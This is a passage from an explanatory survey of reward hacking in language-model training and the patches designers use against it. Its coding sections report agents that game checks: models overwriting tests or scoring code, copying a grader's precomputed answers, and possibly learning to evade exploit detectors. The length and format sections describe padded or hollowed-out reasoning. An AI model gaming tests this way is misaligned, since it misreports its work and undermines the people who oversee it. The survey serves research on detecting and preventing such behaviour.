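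| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Average tokens | MT-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | 58.6% | 254 | 4.44 | 17.4% |
| Length penalty | 57.7% | 227 | 4.23 | 16.6% |
| ODIN | 58.9% | 244 | 4.53 | 18.6% |
| Fitted bias | 62.2% | 174 | 4.82 | 19.0% |

The pattern was the same for Gemma2-9B, with smaller gains in win rate. Quality held up on three different measures, which is reassuring, but the results have no error bars and the IFEval improvement is less than two points.

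Post-hoc calibration, by Huang and colleagues (2025), corrects a reward model's scores for length without retraining the model. It fits a smooth curve of score against length to a set of answers the model has already scored, then subtracts the curve from the scores. This raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by an average of 2.93 points across 33 reward models. Training with the calibrated scores raised length-controlled win rates by about 7 to 9.5 points.

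Other methods treat length bias as a causal problem and aim for a reward that stays the same when only an irrelevant feature of the answer changes. CRM, a causal reward model from 2025, encourages this with a regularization term based on maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Matching distributions is necessary but not sufficient for the reward to ignore the feature. In experiments with Yelp and IMDB reviews, one version of CRM reduced bias and made the trained policies more accurate. Another lowered accuracy on IMDB by up to 21 points, but some unpatched policies also scored below 50 percent, so those training runs may have been faulty.

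Designers can pursue the same aim by adding artificial pairs to the preference data. RRM (2025) mixes answers from different prompts, so that features unrelated to the prompt stop predicting which answer wins. This raised a 9-billion-parameter model's length-controlled win rate from 33.5 to 52.5 percent and shortened its answers, but the reward model's accuracy on reasoning problems fell from 94.6 to 90.6 percent. Kim and colleagues' version of this approach raised a smaller model's win rate from 19.0 to 37.2 percent.

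Bu and colleagues developed a method called ALBM to address the failures on prompts that need long answers. Like ODIN, it separates length from quality, but it then adds the length score back with a weight that depends on the prompt, so a long answer to a request for a detailed guide can still earn a reward for its length. GPT-4o preferred the patched model's answers in 37 percent of comparisons and the unpatched model's in 28 percent. The patched model's answers were also shorter, at 228 tokens against 261. These results come from a single training run, but the design fits the problem better than one that treats all length as bias.

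### A calibration that failed within prompts

Lamparth and colleagues retested post-hoc calibration with five reward models, using best-of-n selection among 64 answers from a small language model. The prompts came from AlpacaEval and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

The calibration succeeded by the measure it targets. Across the pooled answers to all the AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n selection compares only answers to the same prompt, so the relevant correlation is the one among those answers, shown below.

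| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.297 | 0.015 |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 0.030 | 0.146 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.022 | 0.112 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | 0.134 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | 0.074 |

On AlpacaEval, all four newer reward models ended up favoring shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. On GSM8K, all four ended up favoring longer answers, with a stronger bias than before. Only the oldest model, DeBERTa, improved on both benchmarks.

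An invented example shows how this can happen. A simple question has answers of 50 and 100 tokens, with scores of 1.0 and 1.1. A question that calls for an essay has answers of 300 and 350 tokens, with scores of 3.0 and 3.1. Across all four answers, the best-fitting line rises by about 0.008 per token, mostly because the essay question has both longer answers and higher scores. Subtracting that line takes about 0.39 more from the longer answer to each question than from the shorter one. The adjusted scores have no correlation with length across the four answers, but the longer answer to each question has gone from 0.1 ahead to about 0.29 behind. On GSM8K, the correction probably favored longer answers instead, because hard problems tend to have long answers with low scores.

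Calibration did little practical harm. Answers chosen after calibration won 48.2 to 51.2 percent of length-controlled comparisons with those chosen before it. They were significantly worse for two reward models and better for two. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points for the Allen Institute model and changed by at most 0.6 points for the others. Lamparth and colleagues calibrated every reward model at the same default strength, and tuning it for each model might have helped.

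The re-test also covered a method that Fein, one of its co-authors, developed with other colleagues. The method compares long and short answers to the same prompt, finds the direction in the reward model's internal activity that separates them, and removes it. On AlpacaEval, this weakened the within-prompt correlation for all five reward models. The answers chosen with this method won 51.5 to 54.4 percent of comparisons for four of the models, but only 46.2 percent for the Allen Institute model.

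### A length penalty that made a model less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues also ran a full training experiment with the simplest patch, a fixed penalty per token. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, using GRPO and the Skywork Llama reward model from the calibration test. The reward was

reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100),

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. At the highest setting, cutting 50 tokens from an answer was worth 4 points. Each setting had four runs with different random seeds. A run lasted 600 steps, with a KL penalty and groups of four answers of up to 256 tokens each.

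The researchers measured length on new prompts from the same collection as the training prompts. They tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions from MMLU and with questions from TriviaQA. For TriviaQA, the model had to produce the answer itself and state how likely it was to be right. Calibration error is the average gap between that stated confidence and accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

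| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, and MMLU accuracy held. But at the highest setting, the model got far fewer TriviaQA questions right while claiming to be slightly more certain, a problem that a designer who checked only answer length and MMLU would have missed. Training without the penalty had no such effect, so the penalty was responsible. The researchers also challenged the model's correct answers to test for sycophancy, and found no significant change in how often it abandoned them.

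Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as reward bias substitution, in which optimization moves from length to confidence. This is plausible because reward models tend to favor confident answers and a length penalty discourages hedging. But the evidence for substitution is weaker than the evidence of harm. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points, while accuracy fell by 15, and the drop in accuracy accounts for most of the increase in calibration error. The researchers didn't directly test whether the trained models earned more reward by sounding confident. The result could also be largely overcorrection, in which a patch is so strong or badly aimed that it lowers the true reward without shifting optimization to another unwanted feature.

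Without a length penalty, training added only 12 tokens to the average answer, so there was little exploitation of length to remove. Even the milder penalty made answers shorter than they were before training, and the stronger one shortened them further. With the milder penalty, the changes in confidence and accuracy were too small to distinguish clearly from chance.

The size of the harm is uncertain too. With four seeds, the 95 percent confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy at the highest penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52. The experiment covered one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and the researchers didn't check whether the penalized models refused to answer more often.

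Miao and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of length penalty to three larger models with a different reward model. The win rate still declined late in training, and the remaining exploit was excessively cautious refusals, which the penalty didn't discourage. The researchers identified this exploit by reading examples and didn't count refusals in a model trained without the penalty, so the penalty may not have caused them.

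## Length and format rules where answers can be checked

Checking the final answer instead of using a learned reward model does not always prevent length problems, even though a correct solution gets a reward of 1 whether it takes 50 tokens or 5,000. Some models trained with such checks wrote longer and longer wrong solutions, while others cut their explanations to almost nothing. Several rules that designers added to control length or layout then created new exploits.

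### How GRPO came to favor long wrong answers

One cause of long wrong answers is the training algorithm rather than the reward. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, and the standard version then divides each answer's loss by its number of tokens. Suppose a wrong answer has an advantage of −1. Each token gets a penalty of 0.01 if the answer is 100 tokens long, but only 0.001 if it is 1,000 tokens long. Training therefore suppresses short wrong answers faster than long ones, and the wrong answers that remain tend to be long. Among correct answers, training favors short ones, because they get a larger reward per token.

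Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced the problem to this division, which nobody had introduced as a patch. They found the same division in all five open-source implementations of PPO they checked, although the formula for PPO, an older algorithm, doesn't contain it. They suspect it came from pretraining software, which packs text into blocks of a fixed length. Dividing by length is harmless there because the length is constant.

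Their correction, Dr. GRPO, divides every answer's loss by the same constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed. A token in a wrong answer then gets the same penalty however long the answer is. The researchers compared Dr. GRPO with standard GRPO by training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Answers grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising. They kept growing under standard GRPO after the improvement slowed, but Dr. GRPO limited this growth. It also made wrong answers on five benchmarks substantially shorter without reducing accuracy.

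Answer length alone couldn't show whether a model was reasoning better, because the division could also make answers longer as a side effect. Researchers had often taken growing answers as a sign that a model was learning to reason. Some of the growth may well have been useful, since it also occurred with the corrected formula.

Later work shows more clearly that this bias exists than that it matters. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone, which suggests that the incorrect answers cause the growth. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), a small Qwen3 model trained with the standard division wrote much longer incorrect answers than correct ones. But *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) reran some of its experiments with the corrected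 algorithm and found the same trends in performance. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the bias matters little in GRPO because correct and incorrect answers usually contribute about equally to each update. It matters more in GSPO, a variant that compares the probabilities of whole answers instead of single tokens.

DAPO, another variant of GRPO from 2025, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives every token equal weight but long answers more influence. If a group contains one answer of 1,000 tokens and one of 100, the longer answer gets ten elevenths of the weight, whether it is correct or wrong. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) identifies this dependence on length as a bias in its own right, and finds neither way of averaging fully satisfactory. Dr. GRPO has the same imbalance within a group because it also weights all the group's tokens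 equally.

In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), DAPO's averaging consistently produced longer answers than GRPO's, but the longer answers weren't necessarily more accurate. *λ-GRPO* (2025) calls both DAPO and Dr. GRPO partial remedies and proposes learning the weights during training. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026), a practical guide, still recommends Dr. GRPO when answers get longer and accuracy doesn't improve. This advice is sensible because the change takes about one line of code, but a designer should still check answer length afterward.

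### Penalties for answers that run too long

DAPO also includes a penalty for overlong answers. The designer sets a maximum length and a buffer below it. With a maximum of 10,000 tokens and a buffer of 2,000 (the numbers are invented), an answer of up to 8,000 tokens has no deduction. The deduction then rises steadily to 0.5 at 9,000 tokens and 1 at 10,000, where it stops. Training therefore favors an answer slightly past the 8,000-token threshold over one far past it, but doesn't push answers below the threshold to get shorter.

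The exploit appears on problems that need longer answers. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a correct answer of 12,000 tokens ends up with 0, the same as a short wrong guess.

Subtracting a penalty for every token causes trouble even on shorter problems. If all the answers in a group are wrong, their rewards differ only because of the penalty. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of those rewards, which magnifies even a tiny difference, so training will strongly reinforce the shortest wrong answer.

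Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, tried subtracting a length penalty at several strengths. At every strength, the model quickly shortened its answers and its task reward deteriorated. Their alternative, group relative reward rescaling, multiplies the task reward by a factor that depends on length:

reward = task reward × 1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group).

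With α at 0.33, a correct answer of average length earns 0.75 and one twice as long earns 0.60. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length, so shortening it doesn't raise its reward, and every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. Li and colleagues show that when answers are graded only as right or wrong, this is equivalent to subtracting a penalty from correct answers only, which earlier methods already did. Multiplying instead of subtracting extends the same protection to rewards that vary continuously.

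The designer also has to decide what counts as long. Li and colleagues compared their rule with two others that do not penalize wrong answers for length. One cancels the reward for a correct answer longer than a fixed limit. The other, by Arora and Zanette, measures how many standard deviations a correct answer's length is above or below the group's average. The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model after 800 training steps on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, and MATH-500, a set of easier problems.

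| Length rule | AIME score | AIME tokens | MATH-500 score | MATH-500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| Fixed limit, 4k tokens | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
| Fixed limit, 8k tokens | 34.8 | 6,684 | 87.6 | 2,918 |
| Standard deviation, weak | 41.4 | 9,544 | 76.0 | 1,349 |
| Standard deviation, strong | 41.3 | 10,412 | 60.5 | 1,265 |
| Group relative rescaling | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |

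The fixed limits did little damage on the easier problems but lowered the AIME score by more than six points. Dividing by the standard deviation did the reverse. On an easy problem, a model's answers may differ by only a few tokens, so the standard deviation is tiny and a few extra tokens incur a heavy penalty. On a hard problem, the lengths vary widely and the same few tokens barely affect the penalty. In one example, a model asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees wrote a single line of faulty trigonometry and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i.

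Rescaling also worked on a 7-billion-parameter model. Its AIME score rose from 52.4 before training to 60.1, compared with 57.1 under ordinary GRPO, and its answers averaged 7,923 tokens instead of 11,079. Four published models trained to give shorter answers scored between 47.9 and 51.7, but their developers had trained them differently, so the length rule may not explain the whole gap. On two programming benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model's answers were about 32 and 56 percent shorter with rescaling than with GRPO, and its scores were slightly lower.

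The rule still penalizes some correct answers. If every answer in a group is correct, GRPO's advantages depend entirely on length, and the longer answers get negative advantages however small α is. Li and colleagues discard such groups. But if 15 of 16 answers are correct and most are close to the average length, a correct answer roughly 30 percent longer than average still gets a negative advantage with α at 0.33. Li and colleagues proved that no value of α can fully prevent this when nearly all the answers are correct.

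Li and colleagues ran a short trial at the start of training and chose the largest α at which a top-scoring answer of average length almost never had a negative advantage. This was 0.33 for mathematics and programming, but 0.00133 for chat, where a reward model supplied the scores. Using the mathematics setting for chat would have made the penalty about 250 times too strong. As with division by length, the penalty would reward padding when scores were negative, so they first converted the chat scores to a range from 0 to 1.

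### Explanations that disappeared

The opposite problem arises when the designer wants an explanation but checks only the answer. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, trained models at Meta to decide whether posts and accounts broke a written policy. The models were supposed to work through the policy step by step before giving a verdict of true or false. When the reward depended only on the verdict, the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and many became nearly meaningless.

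This exploit also made one of the quality measures misleading. The researchers used another language model and a specialized detector to check the explanations for factual errors. The measured error rate fell during training, but mainly because shorter explanations contain fewer statements that can be wrong. The researchers concluded that the reasoning was no better grounded in the posts or the policy.

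Training the model on example explanations before reinforcement learning kept the structure intact but led to more factual errors, because the model wrote plausible arguments for whatever label it expected to be correct. Keeping an explanation long and well organized wasn't enough to make it honest.

The patch gave equal weight to four rewards, for the correct label, the required format, a length within a target range, and the quality of the reasoning, which a judge scored against a rubric of specific criteria. In one task, for example, the judge checked whether the explanation had compared two profile pictures correctly. The table shows the effect on F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that were real violations with the share of violations that the model flagged.

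| Reward | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Label and format | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Label, format and length | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Label, format, length and rubric | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The length reward helped one model and did nothing for the other, while the rubric helped both. The uncertainty is large, with Qwen3's interval around the F1 score running from 0.41 to 0.58 without the two extra rewards and from 0.51 to 0.71 with them. The order of the results still makes sense, since the rubric rewards particular words rather than just more of them. The rubric score also kept rising after the reward for correct labels had leveled off. However, the rubric reintroduces a learned judge, which a model may be able to exploit, and the number of judgments needed limited how many answers the researchers could sample for each prompt.

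### Explanations full of filler

In *Chart-RVR*, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025) rewarded length directly when training small models to answer questions about charts. Before answering, the model had to name the type of chart, reconstruct the table of data behind it and reason in steps. One of the rewards gave 1 point to any output between 150 and 400 tokens and 0 to the rest.

Some models reached the length target by adding line breaks or repeating the same step. This usually happened early in training, especially in small models that didn't already write out their reasoning reliably. In the worst cases, training collapsed and never recovered, even though the filler earned the full length reward.

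Sinha and colleagues responded with two changes. An output now earned half a point at 100 tokens and the full point above 150, so that a model could lengthen its reasoning gradually. Any output with more than five line breaks in a row got no length reward. The line-break rule covers only one kind of filler, since a model could still repeat a sentence or put a word between the line breaks. Another part of the final reward compared the reasoning with a reference solution, which probably discouraged such filler.

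The researchers didn't test the stepped reward separately, but they trained a model with only the rewards for accuracy, format and length. It did better than the untrained model on four of six benchmarks and worse on the other two. On ChartFC, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell from 69.2 to 58.6 percent. Adding rewards for the chart type, the data table and the reasoning raised accuracy on ChartFC to 77.6 percent, and the model beat the untrained one on all six benchmarks. Most of the improvement apparently came from checking what the model wrote.

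### Tying length to a reference

Some designers avoid choosing one target for every prompt by comparing the answer's length with something else. The penalties in *AffectGPT-RL*, which discouraged padded lists of emotion words, depend on the number of words in the correct list. If the model lists n words and the correct list has m, a list that is too long has its reward multiplied by one of three factors:

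- strict: 1 / (n − m + 1)
- medium: m / n
- loose: log m / log n

If the correct list has four words and the predicted list has eight, the factors are 0.2, 0.5 and about 0.67. A list no longer than the correct one keeps its full reward, so the penalty gives no incentive to omit correct words.

The loose formula has a flaw that the researchers don't discuss. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so if the correct list has only one word, any longer list earns no reward. The supposedly mildest penalty is then the harshest of the three. A designer can find this kind of error by testing the formula on the smallest possible values before training.

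The three penalties also performed more similarly than the first results suggested. Over three runs, the average scores were 67.74 for the strict penalty, 68.05 for the medium one and 68.00 for the loose one. The difference between the last two is well within the variation between runs. The unpatched model's score of 68.39 came from a single run, so even the small drop in score with the penalties is uncertain.

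This approach needs a correct answer whose length is meaningful. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, had no such answer for many of their prompts, which included writing tasks and casual conversation as well as mathematics and science. A verifier model checked the mathematics and science answers against known solutions, while a reward model scored the rest. On the open-ended prompts, the final answers quickly grew longer, but the reasoning before them stayed about the same length. The researchers attributed this to reward models' known preference for long answers.

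The researchers adapted DAPO's sloping penalty to the difference in length between the answer and the reasoning. The penalty was zero for answers up to 512 tokens longer than the reasoning, then rose to 1 at a difference of 2,048 tokens. A second penalty applied to answers longer than 1,024 tokens and reached its maximum of 1 above 4,096. The researchers doubled the sum of the two penalties and subtracted it from a score between −5 and 5.

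This rule rewards padding in the reasoning. Suppose the model writes 500 tokens of reasoning and a 3,000-token answer. The two deductions are 1 and 0.75, which total 3.5 points after doubling. If the model adds 2,000 tokens of reasoning, useful or not, the first deduction disappears and the reward rises by 2 points. The reasoning has no length penalty of its own, and the second deduction stops growing once the answer passes 4,096 tokens.

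The patch worked as intended when the researchers trained on the full mixture of tasks. Reasoning and answers grew together, and answers were shorter than without the penalty. But when the researchers trained on open-ended prompts alone, with the same penalty, the reasoning and answers both began to lengthen sharply after about 50 steps, and the researchers stopped the run at around 150. The mathematics and science problems in the full mixture probably kept the reasoning useful, because padding didn't make those answers correct. The researchers also raised the maximum length gradually during training, from 2,048 to 24,576 tokens, so the penalty wasn't the only limit on length.

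### Rewards for tags, boxes and language

An automatic checker has to find the answer before it can check it, so designers ask models to put the final answer in a marked box or to separate the reasoning and the answer with tags. A format reward usually gives a fixed amount if the output matches the required pattern. Models learn the format quickly. In Chart-RVR, the format reward reached its maximum very early in training and then hardly changed, while accuracy kept improving for about two passes through the data.

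A pattern match can confirm that there is text between two tags, but not that the text is reasoning. In Logic-RL, a 2025 project that trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles, the model sometimes skipped the reasoning, put it inside the answer tags, or went back to reasoning after it had answered. It also filled the reasoning section by repeating the question or a placeholder phrase. The researchers could tighten the rule only after exploits appeared, and they did so repeatedly until it required each tag exactly once and in the right order, with an answer that the program could extract. They also put the opening reasoning tag in the prompt, which made the format easier to follow.

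Partial credit for format can create another loophole. Chart-RVR gives half a point if the reconstructed table is in valid JSON, a standard data format, and another half if it contains the labels for columns and rows. An empty table with both labels would earn both half points. Sinha and colleagues don't report that a model did this, and a correct table earns more. Still, a designer could test for it with a one-line script.

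A required format can also make a model perform worse before training starts. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which hadn't yet gone through reinforcement learning, on five mathematics benchmarks. Its average score was 38.2 percent with the bare question, 26.5 percent with the Qwen developers' prompt, and 0.0 percent with a prompt that asked for tagged reasoning and answers.

The smaller 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 33.1 percent with the bare question and 7.9 percent with the tagged prompt. With suitable training questions, reinforcement learning raised both scores to about 40 percent. The tagged-prompt score alone shows a gain of about 32 points, although the model could already do most of this without the tags. The baseline for a format rule should therefore include the model's score without the format.

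Language is harder to prescribe. DeepSeek found that the predecessor of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, mixed languages in its reasoning, which made the text hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance, a tradeoff DeepSeek accepted. The later projects by Sinha, by Zeng and Huang, and by Liu and Lu list rewards for format but none for language.

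### When the rules held

The most successful length rules did not reward wrong answers for being short. That wasn't enough on its own, because the fixed limits and the standard-deviation rule didn't either, and they still lowered accuracy. The length target also had to suit the problem. The average length of a group worked for mathematics, and the length of the correct list worked for emotion words.

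Rules that asked for more text needed a separate check on its content. The rubric and the comparison with reference reasoning provided this check, and the mathematics problems with checked answers seem to have done the same in the mixed training. Format rules reliably made answers extractable, but following them was poor evidence that a model had reasoned.

Nearly all these patches responded to behavior the researchers had already seen. Many of the comparisons rest on one training run per setting, and researchers introduced several of the patches alongside other changes. The reward arithmetic is more reliable. A designer can calculate the reward for a short wrong answer, an empty table or a page of filler before training, and that calculation would have revealed several of the exploits here.

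## Closing shortcuts in coding tasks and their tests

When tests decide whether code earns a reward, they are the reward function, and a designer can patch it by hardening them. The designer can make the tests check more of what the code does, or isolate the code from whatever checks it. GenProg, an evolutionary program for repairing software, needed tests that checked more.

GenProg scored each candidate repair by the number of tests it passed and made more copies of those with higher scores. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. The tests would have caught this if they had also checked that the output contained the same numbers as the input.

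In another experiment with evolved programs, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in text files. Many perfect scores suddenly appeared because one program had deleted the files. With nothing left to compare, the grader gave full marks to that program and all the others. Extra tests of the output wouldn't have helped, because the fault was that the programs could access the answer files.

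GenProg's users had set only one rule in advance, a limit on processor time, and programs got around it by sleeping forever. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped them. Lehman and colleagues write that in all these cases, researchers eventually got improved programs by revising the score or forbidding certain behavior. They don't say how many revisions this took, so their account is little evidence of how well any single patch worked.

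Agents built on language models exploit tests in similar ways, but they can also read the grading code and plan around it. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had tried out its tasks on people and agents beforehand to make them hard to cheat on. Its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how recent models still raised their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, several sources have since reported longer and more complicated exploits.

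### Hardening the environment for models that are already trained

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured the effect of hardening on 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Each model worked as an agent with a command line, Python and a folder of files, and had 15 minutes for a task such as cleaning data, searching a log or speeding up a program. A grader outside the agent's workspace recomputed the correct result, and a separate set of rules searched the record of the agent's actions for six kinds of exploit. A run could therefore count as both correct and exploitative.

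The unhardened version followed common practice in public benchmarks. Grading scripts were in the agent's workspace, and some files near the inputs contained information about the answers. Thaman tested four hardening measures separately and together.

| Measure | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random names or codes that intermediate results must carry | 5.2% |
| Checks that the agent really did each step | 4.4% |
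| Access only to the files the task needs | 4.1% |
| Protected grader that rejects badly formed output | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The measures' separate reductions total 8.5 points, more than the 6.5 that could be removed, so the measures must overlap. Even the best single measure left more than half of the exploits in place.

Task success was 83.2 percent before hardening and 82.8 percent after, a difference well within chance. One run by OpenAI's o3 suggests why it hardly changed. The task was to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps to do honestly. The model found the grader's precomputed answers in a file and copied them in two steps. After Thaman removed the file, the same model solved the task honestly. Hardening would probably have lowered the success rate if the models had been cheating mainly on tasks they couldn't do.

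Thaman measured the exploit rate using rules that detect only the kinds of exploit listed in advance. A manual check of 50 runs that the rules had flagged and 50 that they hadn't found three false alarms and no missed exploits. But with a sample of only 50, up to about 6 percent of unflagged runs could still contain exploits, which is far more than the 0.8 percent exploit rate that remained after hardening.

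Thaman made harder versions of the tasks, with more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks but the same opportunities to cheat, and all 13 models exploited them more often. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 steps instead of 12. The exploit rate rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent for o3 and from zero to 1.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the second increase is too small to be certain on its own. A designer who measures exploits only on easy tasks will probably underestimate how often they occur.

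Hidden tests may have a similar side effect. When Thaman linked tasks into chains, exploits became much more common at a length of five, the first length that included a step graded on hidden data. Thaman attributes this to agents being unable to check their own work on such a step, which makes a shortcut more attractive. Longer chains also involve more work, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the tests.

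All of these results are for models that had finished training, so they could not learn from the hardened grader. A model in training gets a reward for every exploit that still works. If a model started training with exploits in 0.8 percent of its answers, spread evenly over the tasks, about one in eight groups of 16 answers would contain an exploit for GRPO to reinforce. The exploit rate measured after hardening could therefore rise during training.

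### Training with the loophole open

Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models suggests that reinforcement learning makes models exploit tasks more often. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share the same design and initial training, but R1-Zero was then trained with reinforcement learning, while V3's later training relied mostly on examples. V3 exploited 0.6 percent of tasks and R1-Zero 13.9 percent. Thaman treats this as strong evidence of an association, not proof of the cause, because all of the models' later training differed.

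Researchers tracked the change as it happened in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They trained the model with GRPO on 992 problems from LeetCode, a website for practicing programming. The environment ran the tests through an evaluation function, which the model could overwrite with its own. The prompt named the function but did not reveal the loophole. A correct answer earned 3 points, and properly formatted code earned another 0.5.

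Before training, the model used or tried to use the loophole in 0.09 percent of answers. Each training step used 256 answers, so an attempt would have turned up about once every four steps. The model learned to exploit the loophole within 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, it did so in about 79 percent of its answers to new problems. In another 14 percent, it solved the problem correctly but still overwrote the tests.

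The same model hardly exploited when the researchers trained it without the loophole. Closing a flaw is clearly the best patch when the designer knows about it. The researchers wanted a method that would also work on environments with unknown flaws, so they left the loophole open and tried to detect its use.

With a perfect detector, penalties kept exploits at about zero. The penalized models also solved more problems than the model trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers. Discarding detected exploits instead of penalizing them was slightly less effective. Exploits reached 0.9 percent and were slowly increasing, probably because discarding an answer does not train the model to avoid similar attempts.

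A detector that was right 90 percent of the time did worse. On average, the penalized models used the exploit in 15 percent of answers, because it took over one of the runs. The rewards explain how this could happen. A caught exploit kept the 0.5 points for formatting, the same as an honest wrong answer, while a missed exploit earned 3.5. If the detector caught 90 percent of exploits, the average reward for exploiting was

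0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8,

compared with 0.5 for an honest failure. With these numbers, exploiting earns more than failing honestly unless the detector catches every exploit. The researchers suggest reducing the reward for a caught exploit to −0.5, which would bring the average down to −0.1. The detector would then need to catch more than 75 percent of exploits to make them less rewarding than an honest failure.

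A larger penalty also does more damage when the detector wrongly flags an honest answer. A language model used as the detector caught roughly 85 to 95 percent of exploits, but it flagged so many honest answers that only about half of its classifications were correct. Penalties based on these classifications still gave some protection against the exploit, but the model being trained learned much less about programming.

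Another detector, which used the model's internal activity, was right only about 80 percent of the time, but penalties based on it reduced exploits to zero. That was better than the result with the 90 percent detector, which the researchers had simulated by adding errors to a perfect one, so it could miss any exploit by chance. The detector that used internal activity may have made more of its mistakes on honest answers, and those mistakes don't reward cheating. In the runs where the exploit took over, the detectors' accuracy fell by about 16 points during training, possibly because the model was learning to evade them.

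These results come from one small model and one loophole, with three runs per setting. Most runs ended with either almost no exploits or a great many, so one failure can greatly change a three-run average. The reward calculation is more widely useful, because a designer can repeat it for any detector with a known miss rate.

### Safeguards in a large training run

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company protected its tests in a much larger run. Beam, an open-weight language model, made more than 100 million attempts at nearly a million tasks in programming, mathematics and other fields. At that scale, an exploit that occurs once in 100,000 attempts would appear about a thousand times.

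For software tasks, Reflection AI graded each submission in a separate environment. It applied the model's submitted code changes to a fresh copy of the project, so changes to the model's own workspace couldn't affect the tests. This patch came partly from experience with the company's first generated command-line tasks, which ran the agent and the grader in the same environment. The company separated them after finding that arrangement too easy to exploit.

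Many software tasks start from a real project as it was before a particular change and ask the model to make that change. If the files still contain the project's later history, the model can look up the answer. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that users of SWE-bench Verified, the collection of real software bugs, had found agents doing this. Reflection AI also removed the later history and other files that could reveal the solution.

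Some tasks needed further protection because an agent had created them by removing a feature from a working project. The company searched these projects for surviving copies of the removed code. Its grader also rejected unauthorized changes to the settings that determine which tests run.

Before training, Reflection AI required every command-line task to give full reward to the reference solution and no reward to a script that did nothing, five times out of five. For software tasks, one model looked for tests that accepted wrong solutions, and another looked for tests that rejected reasonable ones. For example, if the instructions leave a file's format open, a grader that accepts only one format will penalize correct work. Reflection AI also discarded command-line tasks that an agent exploited when instructed to cheat.

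During training, another model inspected software submissions that passed their tests, and any it judged to be successful exploits got zero reward. An honest failure presumably also gets zero, so this has the same weakness as the LeetCode penalty. On a task the model can't solve, trying an exploit might earn reward and is never worse than failing honestly, even if the judge catches most exploits. The earlier safeguards reduce this problem by leaving fewer exploits for the judge to find. Reflection AI also discarded command-line tasks that a strong model had failed in a set number of attempts, which removed many of the tasks where cheating would have been the only way to earn reward.

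That filter may have discarded some tasks that were difficult but sound. Reflection AI acknowledges that repeated failure doesn't prove that a task is impossible. It also removed tasks when it saw new exploits in them during training, so its pool of tasks kept shrinking.

For competitive programming problems, Reflection AI gave a reward only if the code passed every test. Programs that handle only the easy cases therefore earn nothing, but nearly correct programs also earn nothing. The company used all these safeguards together, so we can't tell from the run how much each contributed.

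### Timing exploits in programs for graphics processors

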